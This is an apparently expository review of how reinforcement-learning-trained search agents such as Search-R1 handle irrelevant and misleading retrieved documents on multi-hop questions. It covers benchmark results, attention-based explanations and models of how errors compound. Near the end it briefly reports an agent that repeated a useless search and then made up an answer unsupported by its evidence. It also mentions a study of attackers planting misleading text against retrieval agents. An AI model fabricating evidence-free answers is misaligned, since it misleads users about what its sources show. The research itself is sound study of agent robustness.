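# How search agents trained with reinforcement learning handle noisy and irrelevant search results on multi-hop questions

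## How a search agent works and how it is trained

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing queries, reading what a search engine returns, and searching again until it can answer. The older method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), runs one search on the user's question and gives the results to the model, which then writes an answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that a fixed pipeline controls the search in RAG, while a search agent decides for itself when to search, what to ask and how to use the results. Since early 2025, many researchers have trained search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and each update makes its more successful attempts more likely.

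Search agents matter most for multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts one after another, where each step is a hop. On these questions, an irrelevant page that looks relevant can misdirect the rest of the search, because the agent bases each new query on what it has just read.

### The loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents the search loop as tagged text. The model writes its reasoning between "think" tags. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between "search" tags, and the closing tag halts the model. A program then sends the query to the retriever (the search component that returns the top few documents) and pastes the results into the transcript between "information" tags. The model resumes writing with the whole transcript in view. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer between "answer" tags or uses up its four actions. If it writes neither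 a query nor an answer, the program inserts a fixed sentence asking it to rethink. The instructions prescribe this format and leave the rest to the model, including how often to search. A complete attempt, including the reasoning, queries, documents and answer, is called a rollout.

An agent might be asked, "Which river flows through the city where the author of *The Trial* was born?" In a good rollout, it searches for the author and finds Franz Kafka, searches for Kafka's birthplace and finds Prague, then searches for the river and finds the Vltava. But if the first search returns a page about the 1962 film of *The Trial*, which Orson Welles wrote and directed, the agent may take Welles for the author because the title matches and the page names a writer. It will then look up his birthplace, Kenosha in Wisconsin, and the river there, the Pike. Each later query works as intended, but the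 answer is still wrong. The action budget makes this worse because three searches and an answer use up all four actions, so an agent that wastes its first query has to skip a hop or find two facts on one page.

Jin and colleagues give a real example of the loop working. The question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a fragrance called Curious. A model trained with reinforcement learning but no search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent found the fragrance's page, which identified the singer as Britney Spears, and then found her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. It then ran an unnecessary third search on McComb. Jin and colleagues interpret this as self-verification, though it could as easily be a wasted search.

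### The objective and the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models assumes that the model wrote the whole text under judgement. Here part of the text comes from the retriever, so Jin and colleagues put the search engine $\mathcal{R}$ into the objective as part of the environment:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, \mathcal{R})}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

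Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that its rollouts $y$ for questions $x$, produced together with the search engine, receive a higher average reward $r$. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model, and its weight $\beta$ is small (0.001 in Search-R1). Training does not change the search engine, but the engine's quality strongly affects what the agent learns.

Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is an exact match (EM) with the reference answer after normalising case, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. Rewarding format helps mainly models that have had no instruction training ("base" models). In a follow-up to Search-R1,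 *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), adding a format reward raised the average EM of a base model with 3 billion parameters (3B) from 30.3% to 38.9%. For instruction-tuned models the effect was small and sometimes negative. None of these rewards measures whether an individual search was good, which step rewards are meant to do.

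### Comparing rollouts within a group

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the question may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, deals with this by running the same question several times and scoring each rollout against the others. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the score, called the advantage, for rollout $i$ in a group of $G$:

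$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the agent attempts the Kafka question four times, and the only accepted answer is "Vltava".

| Rollout | Answer | EM reward | Advantage (EM) | F1 reward | Advantage (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kafka, Prague, Vltava | Vltava | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2. Welles, Kenosha, Pike River | Pike River | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.63 |
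| 3. Same searches as rollout 1 | Vltava River | 0 | −1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4. Finds the film page, then answers from memory | Vltava | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.82 |

With EM, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of plus or minus one. The update then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in rollouts 1 and 4 and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in rollouts 2 and 3. It therefore reinforces the query that fetched the film page in rollout 4 as much as the good queries in rollout 1, and it penalizes the flawless searches in rollout 3 because of one extra word in the answer. Using F1 fixes the penalty in rollout 3 but still reinforces the bad query in rollout 4. Over thousands of questions, such errors should partly average out, since bad queries lead to wrong answers more often than good ones do.

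If all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the learning signal vanishes, as *RePO* (2025) points out. This is likely early in training on questions with three or four hops. If exactly one rollout succeeds, the standard deviation falls to 0.43 and that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, compared with +1 for each success when there are two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias toward questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The figures also depend on the convention used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ changes the advantages for two successes from ±1 to ±0.87.

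GRPO then multiplies each advantage by the new model's probability of the text divided by the old model's. It clips this ratio, to between 0.8 and 1.2 in Search-R1, so that no single batch changes the model much. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, clips the ratio in the same way but calculates advantages using a second trained model, the critic, which predicts the reward from a partial rollout. The DeepSeek supplement argues that this prediction is very hard when the only reward comes at the end.

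In Search-R1, however, PPO is the default and produced the main results. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps. With the 7B base model, PPO reached an average exact match (EM) of 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%. With the instruction-tuned 7B model, GRPO was slightly ahead, 39.6% to 38.5%. The format reward from the follow-up raised the GRPO-trained base model to 42.0%, so much of the base-model gap seems to come from malformed output.

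### Why the loss skips retrieved text

A rollout contains a lot of text that the model did not write. Each search can add up to 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with perhaps a few dozen tokens of reasoning. If the update treated all tokens alike, rollout 1 would train the model to produce encyclopedia prose about Kafka and rollout 2 would train it not to produce true sentences about Welles, neither of which has anything to do with searching well.

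Search-R1 therefore marks each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the retriever supplied it, and computes the loss and the drift penalty only over the tokens marked 1. *ReSearch* (Chen and colleagues) does the same. The model still reads the documents, and they affect every word it writes afterwards, but it is not trained to generate them. In Search-R1's 7B experiment, the average EM was 43.1% with this masking and 34.3% without it, and the masked model did better on all seven test sets. At 3B the gain was smaller, 30.3% against 26.2%, and the masked model did very slightly worse on the two hardest multi-hop sets.

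Because retrieved text is masked from the training loss, a model trained with an outcome reward learns to handle a bad document only from what it wrote after reading it and whether its final answer was right.

### Kinds of retrieval noise

A gold document contains a fact needed for the correct answer, and a distractor is a returned document that does not help. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) models each returned document as drawn from a mixture of relevant, distracting and random documents. Random documents have low similarity to the query and no useful content. A page on volcanoes would be a random distractor for the Kafka question. The film page is a hard distractor because it resembles the question.

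*NOVA* (2026) further divides hard distractors by what they share with the query. For the query "river through Prague", a page about Prague's trams shares the entity, a page about the rivers of other capitals shares the relation, and a page on Central European geography shares only the theme, but none of these pages contains the answer.

A counterfactual document is on topic but supports a wrong answer. For example, a page that says Kafka was born in Vienna leads the agent to answer "the Danube". *Worse than Zero-shot* (2025) distinguishes fabricated documents, which contradict the truth, from misleading ones, which are partly true but distort it through framing or omission. The film page fits neither category, because everything on it can be accurate and the error arises when the agent mistakes the film's writer for the novel's author. *RbFT* (2025) controls the amount of noise by replacing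 each returned document with a defective one at a chosen probability, a common design in robustness experiments.

Most of these definitions come from work on one-shot RAG. An agent that searches several times also runs into repeated results, when a reworded query returns the same pages, and missing gold documents, when a search returns nothing useful. Relevance also changes from hop to hop. The page about Prague is gold for the last hop but shares almost no words with the original question.

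### The usual test sets

Search-R1 trains on questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA and tests on seven datasets, three of which are mostly single-hop. These are NQ, which contains real user queries, TriviaQA, which has trivia questions worded differently from the evidence, and PopQA, which has questions about specific entities. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), PopQA helps separate the contribution of retrieval from that of memorised facts.

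The other four are multi-hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, including some that compare two entities. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions generated from Wikipedia and a database of facts. According to *ConRAG* (2026), some of them use a logical rule to combine two relations into one ("father of the father" becomes "paternal grandfather"), so the wording gives no hint of the intermediate person. Bamboogle has only 125 two-hop questions, all written by hand so that an ordinary search engine does not answer them directly.

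*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of 25,000 multi-hop questions meant to be harder to answer by shortcut than those in earlier datasets. The paper gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader can answer it without identifying Kurt Vonnegut, because only one person in the supplied text is known for a satirical novel. If a model answers each hop correctly with probability $p$, it should get a $k$-hop question right with probability at most $p^k$, whereas a model that guesses from the last hop alone succeeds with a probability $r$ that does not fall as hops are added. A good test keeps $r$ below $p^k$. Trivedi and colleagues therefore built the questions by chaining single-hop ones, and discarded any pair whose second question a strong model could answer with the first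 answer blanked out. The test set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions.

In the standard setup, the agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with E5, a dense retriever (one that compares vectors rather than matching words), and receives three documents per query. *Model What Matters* (2026) still uses this setup, with a limit of five turns. Scores from different papers are often not comparable, however, because setups and test sizes vary. *ReSeek* (2025) lists search agents that train on different questions, search a 2019 Wikipedia or the live internet, or count an answer as correct if it contains the reference. *ARBOR* (2026) tests on only 200 questions from each of the larger multi-hop sets, so one question changes the score by half a percentage point.

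A more serious problem for the study of noise is that models already know many of the answers. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 3,869 evaluation questions without retrieval, and it scored 36.65% EM (Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%). *DeepStress* (2026) gave agents simulated search results in which every relevant document was false, and the agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. A correct answer to such a question doesn't show whether the agent recognized the bad documents or already knew the answer.

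BrowseComp-Plus largely avoids this, and accuracy there fell almost to zero in the same test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, started from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 very hard web-research questions. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find pages supporting each clue, and then 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking and completing the evidence. That left 830 questions. To collect distractors, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and kept the pages it returned. The resulting fixed collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 hard distractors per question. They use "gold" only for the documents that contain the final answer, about three per question. *CORE* (2026) uses the same questions and documents, so scores over more than a year share a common base.

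### What Search-R1 achieved

The table shows EM for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, when it answers directly, when it answers after one search (RAG), and after Search-R1 training with PPO.

| Test set | Questions | No search | One search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 3,610 | 13.4% | 34.9% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 40.8% | 58.5% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 14.0% | 39.2% | 45.7% |
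| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 18.3% | 29.9% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12,576 | 25.0% | 23.5% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 3.1% | 5.8% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 12.0% | 20.8% | 43.2% |
| Average | | 18.1% | 30.4% | 43.1% |

Jin and colleagues report gains over one-search RAG of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain, since the same model trained that way without a search engine averaged 27.6%. The relative gains over one-search RAG are largest on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, the two sets where one-search RAG scores lowest. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching once was slightly worse than not searching, which suggests that retrieved text can hurt. The average counts each set equally, so Bamboogle's 125 questions weigh as much as PopQA's 14,267.

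These are early results from small models. The 7B agent still failed four out of five MuSiQue questions, while a 14B version scored 24.1% on MuSiQue and 47.9% on average. The 3B base model scored 4.9% on MuSiQue, below some untrained baselines, so at that size the benefit was mostly on single-hop questions.

BrowseComp-Plus is much harder. Chen and colleagues tested a 32B Search-R1 model on it, using GPT-4.1 rather than exact match to judge the answers. The model got 3.86% right with BM25, a retriever that matches words, and 10.36% with a strong dense retriever. GPT-5 got 55.9% and 70.1% with the same two retrievers. The Search-R1 model made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than twenty. Qwen3-32B, a general model that also scored 10.36% with the dense retriever, answered 83% correctly when given all the evidence documents, so reading ability was probably not the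 main obstacle for models of this size. Training small models further has helped only a little so far. *CAFE* (2026) reports 4.4% exact match for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 7.7% for its best trained version.

Jin and colleagues also trained the 7B Search-R1 agent with one, three or five documents per query. Average EM was 37.5% with one document, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. With five, the training reward rose fastest at first, then declined and became unstable. They suggest that one document too often misses the needed fact, while five bring in irrelevant passages that may also teach the model to rely less on search results. They did not test this explanation by varying the noise separately from the number of documents.

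## What irrelevant documents do to a model's answer

Jin and colleagues compared one, three and five documents per query, but this could not separate the effect of noise from the effect of finding a gold document. Experimenters can separate the two by giving the model a question and a set of passages, recording its answer, then changing the passages and asking again. Because the model writes no queries, any change in its accuracy comes from how it reads the passages.

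Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, ran a small version of this test with Llama-2-7B and 500 questions from Natural Questions. The model scored 43.2% EM with one gold passage alone. Adding nine passages that a dense retriever ranked highly but that did not contain the answer cut this to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on the gold passage's position. The model scored 8.0% with noise passages alone, compared with 23.6% from memory with no documents. So besides hiding the gold passage, the noise kept the model from giving answers it already knew. Llama-2 is a 2023 model, and newer ones resist noise better, though how much better is disputed.

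### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a much larger test on seven reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on 11 existing datasets. Three are question-answering sets that come with documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), and three test logic, mathematics and science. Three more concern alignment: two ask about a model's self-awareness and its wish to survive, and the third, BBQ, measures social bias. The last two, from TauBench, simulate customer service in a shop and an airline, where the model has to use tools. Each model faces the same 2,766 problems in four settings:

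- no distractor;
- random documents, 100 passages per question sampled from a collection based on HotpotQA;
- random chat, 20 unrelated conversations from logs of real chatbot use;
- a hard distractor matched to the question.

One SealQA question asks who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. The hard distractor is a thread of fan comments about Taylor Swift's fourth win, but further down, the text lists a sound engineer, Serban Ghenea, with five wins.

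The table gives the average over all 11 datasets and, separately, the scores on MuSiQue.

| Model | Average, no distractor | Average, hard | MuSiQue, no distractor | MuSiQue, random documents | MuSiQue, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 45.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
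| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 32.7 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

Hard distractors produced the lowest average for every model. A high average without noise gave little protection. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best clean average but lost 38% of it, while gpt-oss-120b lost 30%. The 8B DeepSeek model had the largest relative drop, 80.6%, which is the source of the paper's headline figure, "up to 80%".

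That headline figure depends on how Lee and colleagues average the scores. They use the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero can outweigh all the rest. The 8B model's score on the TauBench shop test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the 0.8 accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. Without that test, the model's harmonic mean would fall by 51%, and an ordinary average of all 11 scores falls by 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary average falls by 29% instead of 38%. These losses are still large, but in the worst case they are roughly half the headline figure.

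The MuSiQue scores don't have this problem, but they are worse than they look because of how they are measured. On benchmarks that originally used accuracy, Lee and colleagues instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, with $k=8$ unless the benchmark sets its own value. A model that answers a question correctly on half its tries scores over 99% on that question. A score of 37.4 therefore means that Gemini-2.5-Pro would get all eight answers wrong on most MuSiQue questions.

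On MuSiQue, however, the losses varied widely between models. Five of the models lost between 36 and 54 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13 and gpt-oss-120b lost 21. The results on MultihopRAG were similarly uneven, with Gemini-2.5-Pro falling from 84.0 to 33.0 and gpt-oss-120b only from 77.0 to 72.4. Model size does not explain these differences well. In a separate test on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, robustness improved with size, but the 14B and 32B models were almost equally robust.

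Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard distractors for NoisyBench's reasoning, alignment and tool datasets, so they may not resemble anything a search engine returns. It also screened them, rejecting any that changed the question or gave away the answer (2.7% of the data). Gemini-2.5-Pro was also one of the models tested, and it acted as second judge on answers that a first check had marked wrong. For the three question-answering sets, Lee and colleagues used the distractors that the datasets already contain, so the concern about model-written distractors does not apply to the MuSiQue result, which is the closest to a search agent's work.

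Other features of the design limit how far the results apply to search. The clean prompts are short and most of the distractors exceed 12,000 tokens, so comparing the two settings doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. The distractor also comes before the question as one block, whereas in a Search-R1 transcript the question comes first, documents arrive a few at a time, and the agent can search again if they look useless.

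### Random and hard distractors

Distractors do more harm when they resemble the question. On MuSiQue, 100 random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 2.3 points, while hard distractors lowered it by 49.9. Lee and colleagues grouped problems into five bins by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that models use the extra words to work out whether a similar-looking text matters.

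Random documents can still do harm. They lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on MultihopRAG from 70.0 to 41.0, while hard distractors lowered it only to 63.3. In one BBQ example, a lawyer and a bartender discuss their careers, and the model has to say who did well in school. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell, but after reading unrelated encyclopedia text, a model relied on a stereotype and chose the lawyer. Lee and colleagues overstate the effect of random documents on BBQ, though. They attribute drops from 94.0 to 60.5 and from 93.0 to 33.7 to random distractors, but in their results, those lower scores are for hard distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

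In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents next to the gold one could *raise* accuracy, by up to about 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect under the original conditions, which used 2023 models compressed to 4-bit precision, asked for answers of at most five tokens and cut the output off at 15. They then gave the models their proper chat format, a limit of 100 tokens and gentler instructions. Accuracy without the random documents rose, and the benefit of adding them shrank, disappearing entirely for several newer models. Much of the original effect came from truncated and malformed answers. Hard distractors lowered accuracy in both studies.

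In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the share of hard distractors grows. They kept the prompt at a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens to separate the effect of content from that of length. Each prompt held one gold passage, some hard distractors that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia, and filler, which was either random passages or a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. Another model discarded any distractor that contained the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy occurred as the hard share rose from zero to 10%, compared with 10% if the decline had been steady. The same early drop appeared on HotpotQA and in models from 7B to 80B.

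Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Each token gets a score, the model exponentiates the scores, and it divides by their sum so that the weights add up to one. If a share $p$ of the distractor text is hard, the weight left for the gold passage is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

where $a$ is the pull the distractor text would have if it were all filler, $b$ its pull if it were all hard, and $c$ that of the question and instructions. Because of the exponent, a modest difference in scores becomes an enormous ratio. In Llama-3.1-8B the gold passage outscored filler by about 7 to 10 and hard distractors by only 2 to 3. The average gap of 5.83 makes $b/a$ about 340, so a hard token pulls as much attention as 340 filler tokens. At $p = 0.1$ hard distractors already take 97% of all the attention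 that goes to distractors. The first tenth raises the distractors' total pull about 35-fold, and the other nine tenths raise it only about tenfold more.

This accounts for the shape of the curve, but it is less clear that attention is the cause. When Gao and colleagues sharpened the attention weights at inference, which should favour the gold passage, accuracy fell at every noise level. They argue that the change disrupted a model trained with the normal setting. Lee and colleagues offer weaker evidence about attention. They added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems and found that a 4B Qwen3 model's attention to this distractor was much higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The extra attention might result from the model's confusion rather than cause it.

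Even short distractors can lower a model's accuracy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, inserted irrelevant passages with a median length of 37 words into 60 graduate economics problems. Accuracy across 38 models dropped by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the models did worse. On average, models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals.

### Longer reasoning under noise

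Lee and colleagues found that thinking for longer did not help models deal with irrelevant passages. They sampled five answers to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of the groups. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model they tested this way. Without distractors, the result depended on the dataset, and on MuSiQue the longer answers were more accurate.

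The comparison is among answers to the same question, so the pattern can't arise just because hard questions get long answers. But nobody controlled how long the model reasoned, and an attempt that has already gone wrong may run long because the model keeps meeting contradictions. The reversal on MuSiQue shows that distractors change what a long answer indicates, but it doesn't show that cutting the reasoning short would help.

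Comparisons between kinds of model don't consistently show that reasoning itself is the problem. In Akimitsu's experiment, models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot reason at all. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points with or without the irrelevant passage, so the gap stayed the same. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) did find harm in a study of images. Reasoning-trained models mentioned irrelevant visual cues more often than their base versions did, and they did so more often in wrong answers. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieved documents helped instruction-tuned models modestly on hard reasoning tests, while the corresponding reasoning models often gained little or got worse. However, the reasoning models were already much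 stronger without documents, so they had less to gain.

### Agents with tools

Lee and colleagues also turned the reasoning models into agents with a retriever and a calculator. The agents beat the plain models in the clean setting but did worse in all three noisy settings. The paper shows these results in a chart without exact figures, so it is uncertain how large these differences are.

Lee and colleagues suggest that agents treat tool output as reliable, that a guess based on a distractor returns in later planning steps and so carries the error from one search to the next, and that a contaminated prompt leads to pointless extra tool calls, which bring in more irrelevant text. All three explanations are plausible, but they did not run a test that separates them. The noise was also in the prompt from the beginning, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how an agent handles a bad page that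 its own query fetched. They also propose a training set and a reward for finding the helpful passage.

### Newer models and real search results

The NoisyBench models date from 2025. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested newer ones on 144 questions whose answers change over time, many of them multi-hop. Given only the gold documents, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly. The other conditions added about the same amount of text in each case:

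| Documents added to the gold ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and pages answering a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| The above plus false pages, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

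With natural distractors, the loss is between 8 and 15 points, much less than the Gemini models lost on MuSiQue. The loss reaches 27 points or more only with false pages, such as old news with a new date or a copy of the gold page with a name swapped. The bottom row probably overstates the models' weakness, because a reader who cannot see the source has little reason to prefer the true page to a near-identical false one. Two annotators could still find the right answer in a sample of 30 questions, but Hu and colleagues do not rule out that some other questions became unanswerable.

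They also report that NoisyBench's distractors lower SealQA scores by only about 1%, and conclude that such noise is too easy. Gemini-2.5-Pro's loss of 1.6 points on SealQA with hard distractors is consistent with this, but gpt-oss-120b's loss of 22.8 points and the results for most other models in the benchmark are not.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro with live web search, where the models scored 70.1% and 64.6%, and then diagnosed the failures. For each failure, they checked whether the searches had found the necessary evidence and asked the model again with only the gold documents. If the model then succeeded, they put the other search results back and counted a renewed failure as distraction. Among the failures they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini-3.1-Pro's involved a reading error, while 27.8% and 23.1% involved a bad query or a failed search.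 A failure could count as both. Most of the reading errors were distraction, and the rest were misreadings of the gold documents. This is the best evidence that the reading problem persists in recent models with real search results, though the questions were chosen because old and new answers to them coexist online. Hu and colleagues contrast their result with *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which by their account found that reasoning models did as well with noise as with gold documents alone.

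When gold documents are missing, recent models do better. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia, comparing cases where the top five results included every gold document with cases where at least one was missing. GPT-5's wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%, while its refusals to answer rose from 1.8% to 26.5%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, went from 22.4% wrong to 31.0%. The prompt encouraged models to admit that they did not know, and only about 6% of the questions were multi-hop. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025) found that most models recognise when irrelevant documents leave a question unanswerable, but judge the credibility of sources poorly. A model can therefore be good at recognising that nothing it has read answers the question and still choose wrongly when a plausible distractor appears alongside the gold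 document. Search-R1's exact-match training reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

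## How one bad search affects the next

In NoisyBench, the experimenters gave the models their passages. A search agent finds passages with its own queries, so a misreading at one hop can also change the evidence it sees at the next.

In the Kafka example, the agent that reads the film page and mistakes Orson Welles for the author then finds his birthplace and the river there. The results of the second and third searches are true and match their queries, so checking them against those queries would not reveal the mistake. The agent can find it only by going back to the original question and checking whether Welles is the author it refers to.

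A page on the film would probably mention Kafka's novel, so the agent could correct its mistake by rereading that page. But it has only three searches. If it catches the mistake immediately, it has two left, just enough to find Kafka's birthplace and the river in Prague. If it catches the mistake after searching for Welles, it has one search left for two facts, and after searching for Kenosha it has none.

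Similar chains occur in real runs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that gave clues about a state and asked for its state bird. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model, took this to allow a state outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, found ways to make the other clues fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". The right answer was the mountain bluebird, Idaho's state bird. Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, found it by going through candidate states one at a time, using 37 searches, one fewer than GLM.

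A wrong search can also leave an agent stuck. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an agent that searched for the television network NBC when the question required CBS. The agent repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer, an example of evidence fabrication (reasoning that relies on facts absent from the retrieved documents).

### A simple model of compounding errors

Suppose that each hop succeeds with probability $p$, and that the agent repairs a failed hop with probability $r$ before the error reaches the answer. A chain of $k$ hops then succeeds with probability

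$$P_k = \big(p + (1-p)\,r\big)^k$$

If each hop succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.8 and the agent never repairs an error, all three hops succeed $0.8^3$ = 51% of the time. If the agent repairs half its errors, each hop effectively succeeds 90% of the time, and all three succeed 73% of the time.

| Errors repaired | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| Half | 81% | 73% | 66% |
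| Four in five | 92% | 88% | 85% |

Papers often quote success rates that assume an agent never recovers from an error. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), for instance, calculates that an agent with 90% accuracy per step would complete ten hops 35% of the time.

The formula assumes that hops are independent and equally hard. *PRISMA* (2026) points out that hops generally depend on each other because later queries contain earlier answers, so the exact calculation multiplies the probabilities that each hop succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Questions also differ in difficulty. If half of all questions had $p = 1$ and the other half $p = 0.6$, the average would still be 0.8, but 61% of three-hop chains would succeed without repair, instead of 51%.

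The repair rate $r$ is harder to guess. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) measured something close to it in *When Failures Propagate*. They ran an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on three-hop MuSiQue questions and kept the runs that ended in a correct answer. They replayed each run with a fault at a chosen hop: empty results, off-topic documents, an added false claim or outdated evidence. From the next hop on, the agent continued freely. It still answered correctly in 82% of 240 trials with the fault at the first hop, 84% of 224 at the second and 82% of 120 at the third. So the repair rate was nearly constant across hops, as the simple model assumes, and much higher than one half.

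Agents recovered less often when the fault was harder to see. In a second experiment, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents, using GPT-4o-mini as well as Claude and adding questions from HotpotQA. The agents recovered in 71% of trials at the first hop, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. With $p = 0.8$, these rates would give a success rate of about 76%, close to the figure for repairing half of all errors. The drop at the third hop is consistent with late errors leaving less time for repair. But the third-hop rate comes from only 48 trials, all on MuSiQue, while the earlier hops include the easier HotpotQA questions.

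These recovery rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The collection of documents stayed clean, so an agent that searched again could find the true version, whereas a misleading page in a real collection will keep coming up. The questions in the first experiment were ones the agent could already answer, perhaps partly from memory. Some of the altered facts were also implausible. In one trial the experimenters replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison", and the agent finally reported that it could not find the president's name. Across the experiment, the altered value appeared in a later query in only 6% of the trials where the agent searched again. An agent would be much more likely to believe the film page. However, some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs, because there was no control in which the agent continued without a fault.

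*Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026), which studies attackers who plant misleading text, argues that later hops rarely correct a wrong entity and often build a consistent chain around it. By its estimate, a 30% risk of corruption at each hop gives a 66% chance of corrupting a three-hop chain. Pothuru and colleagues' results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for accidental errors in a clean collection, but it may be more accurate where the misleading document stays in place.

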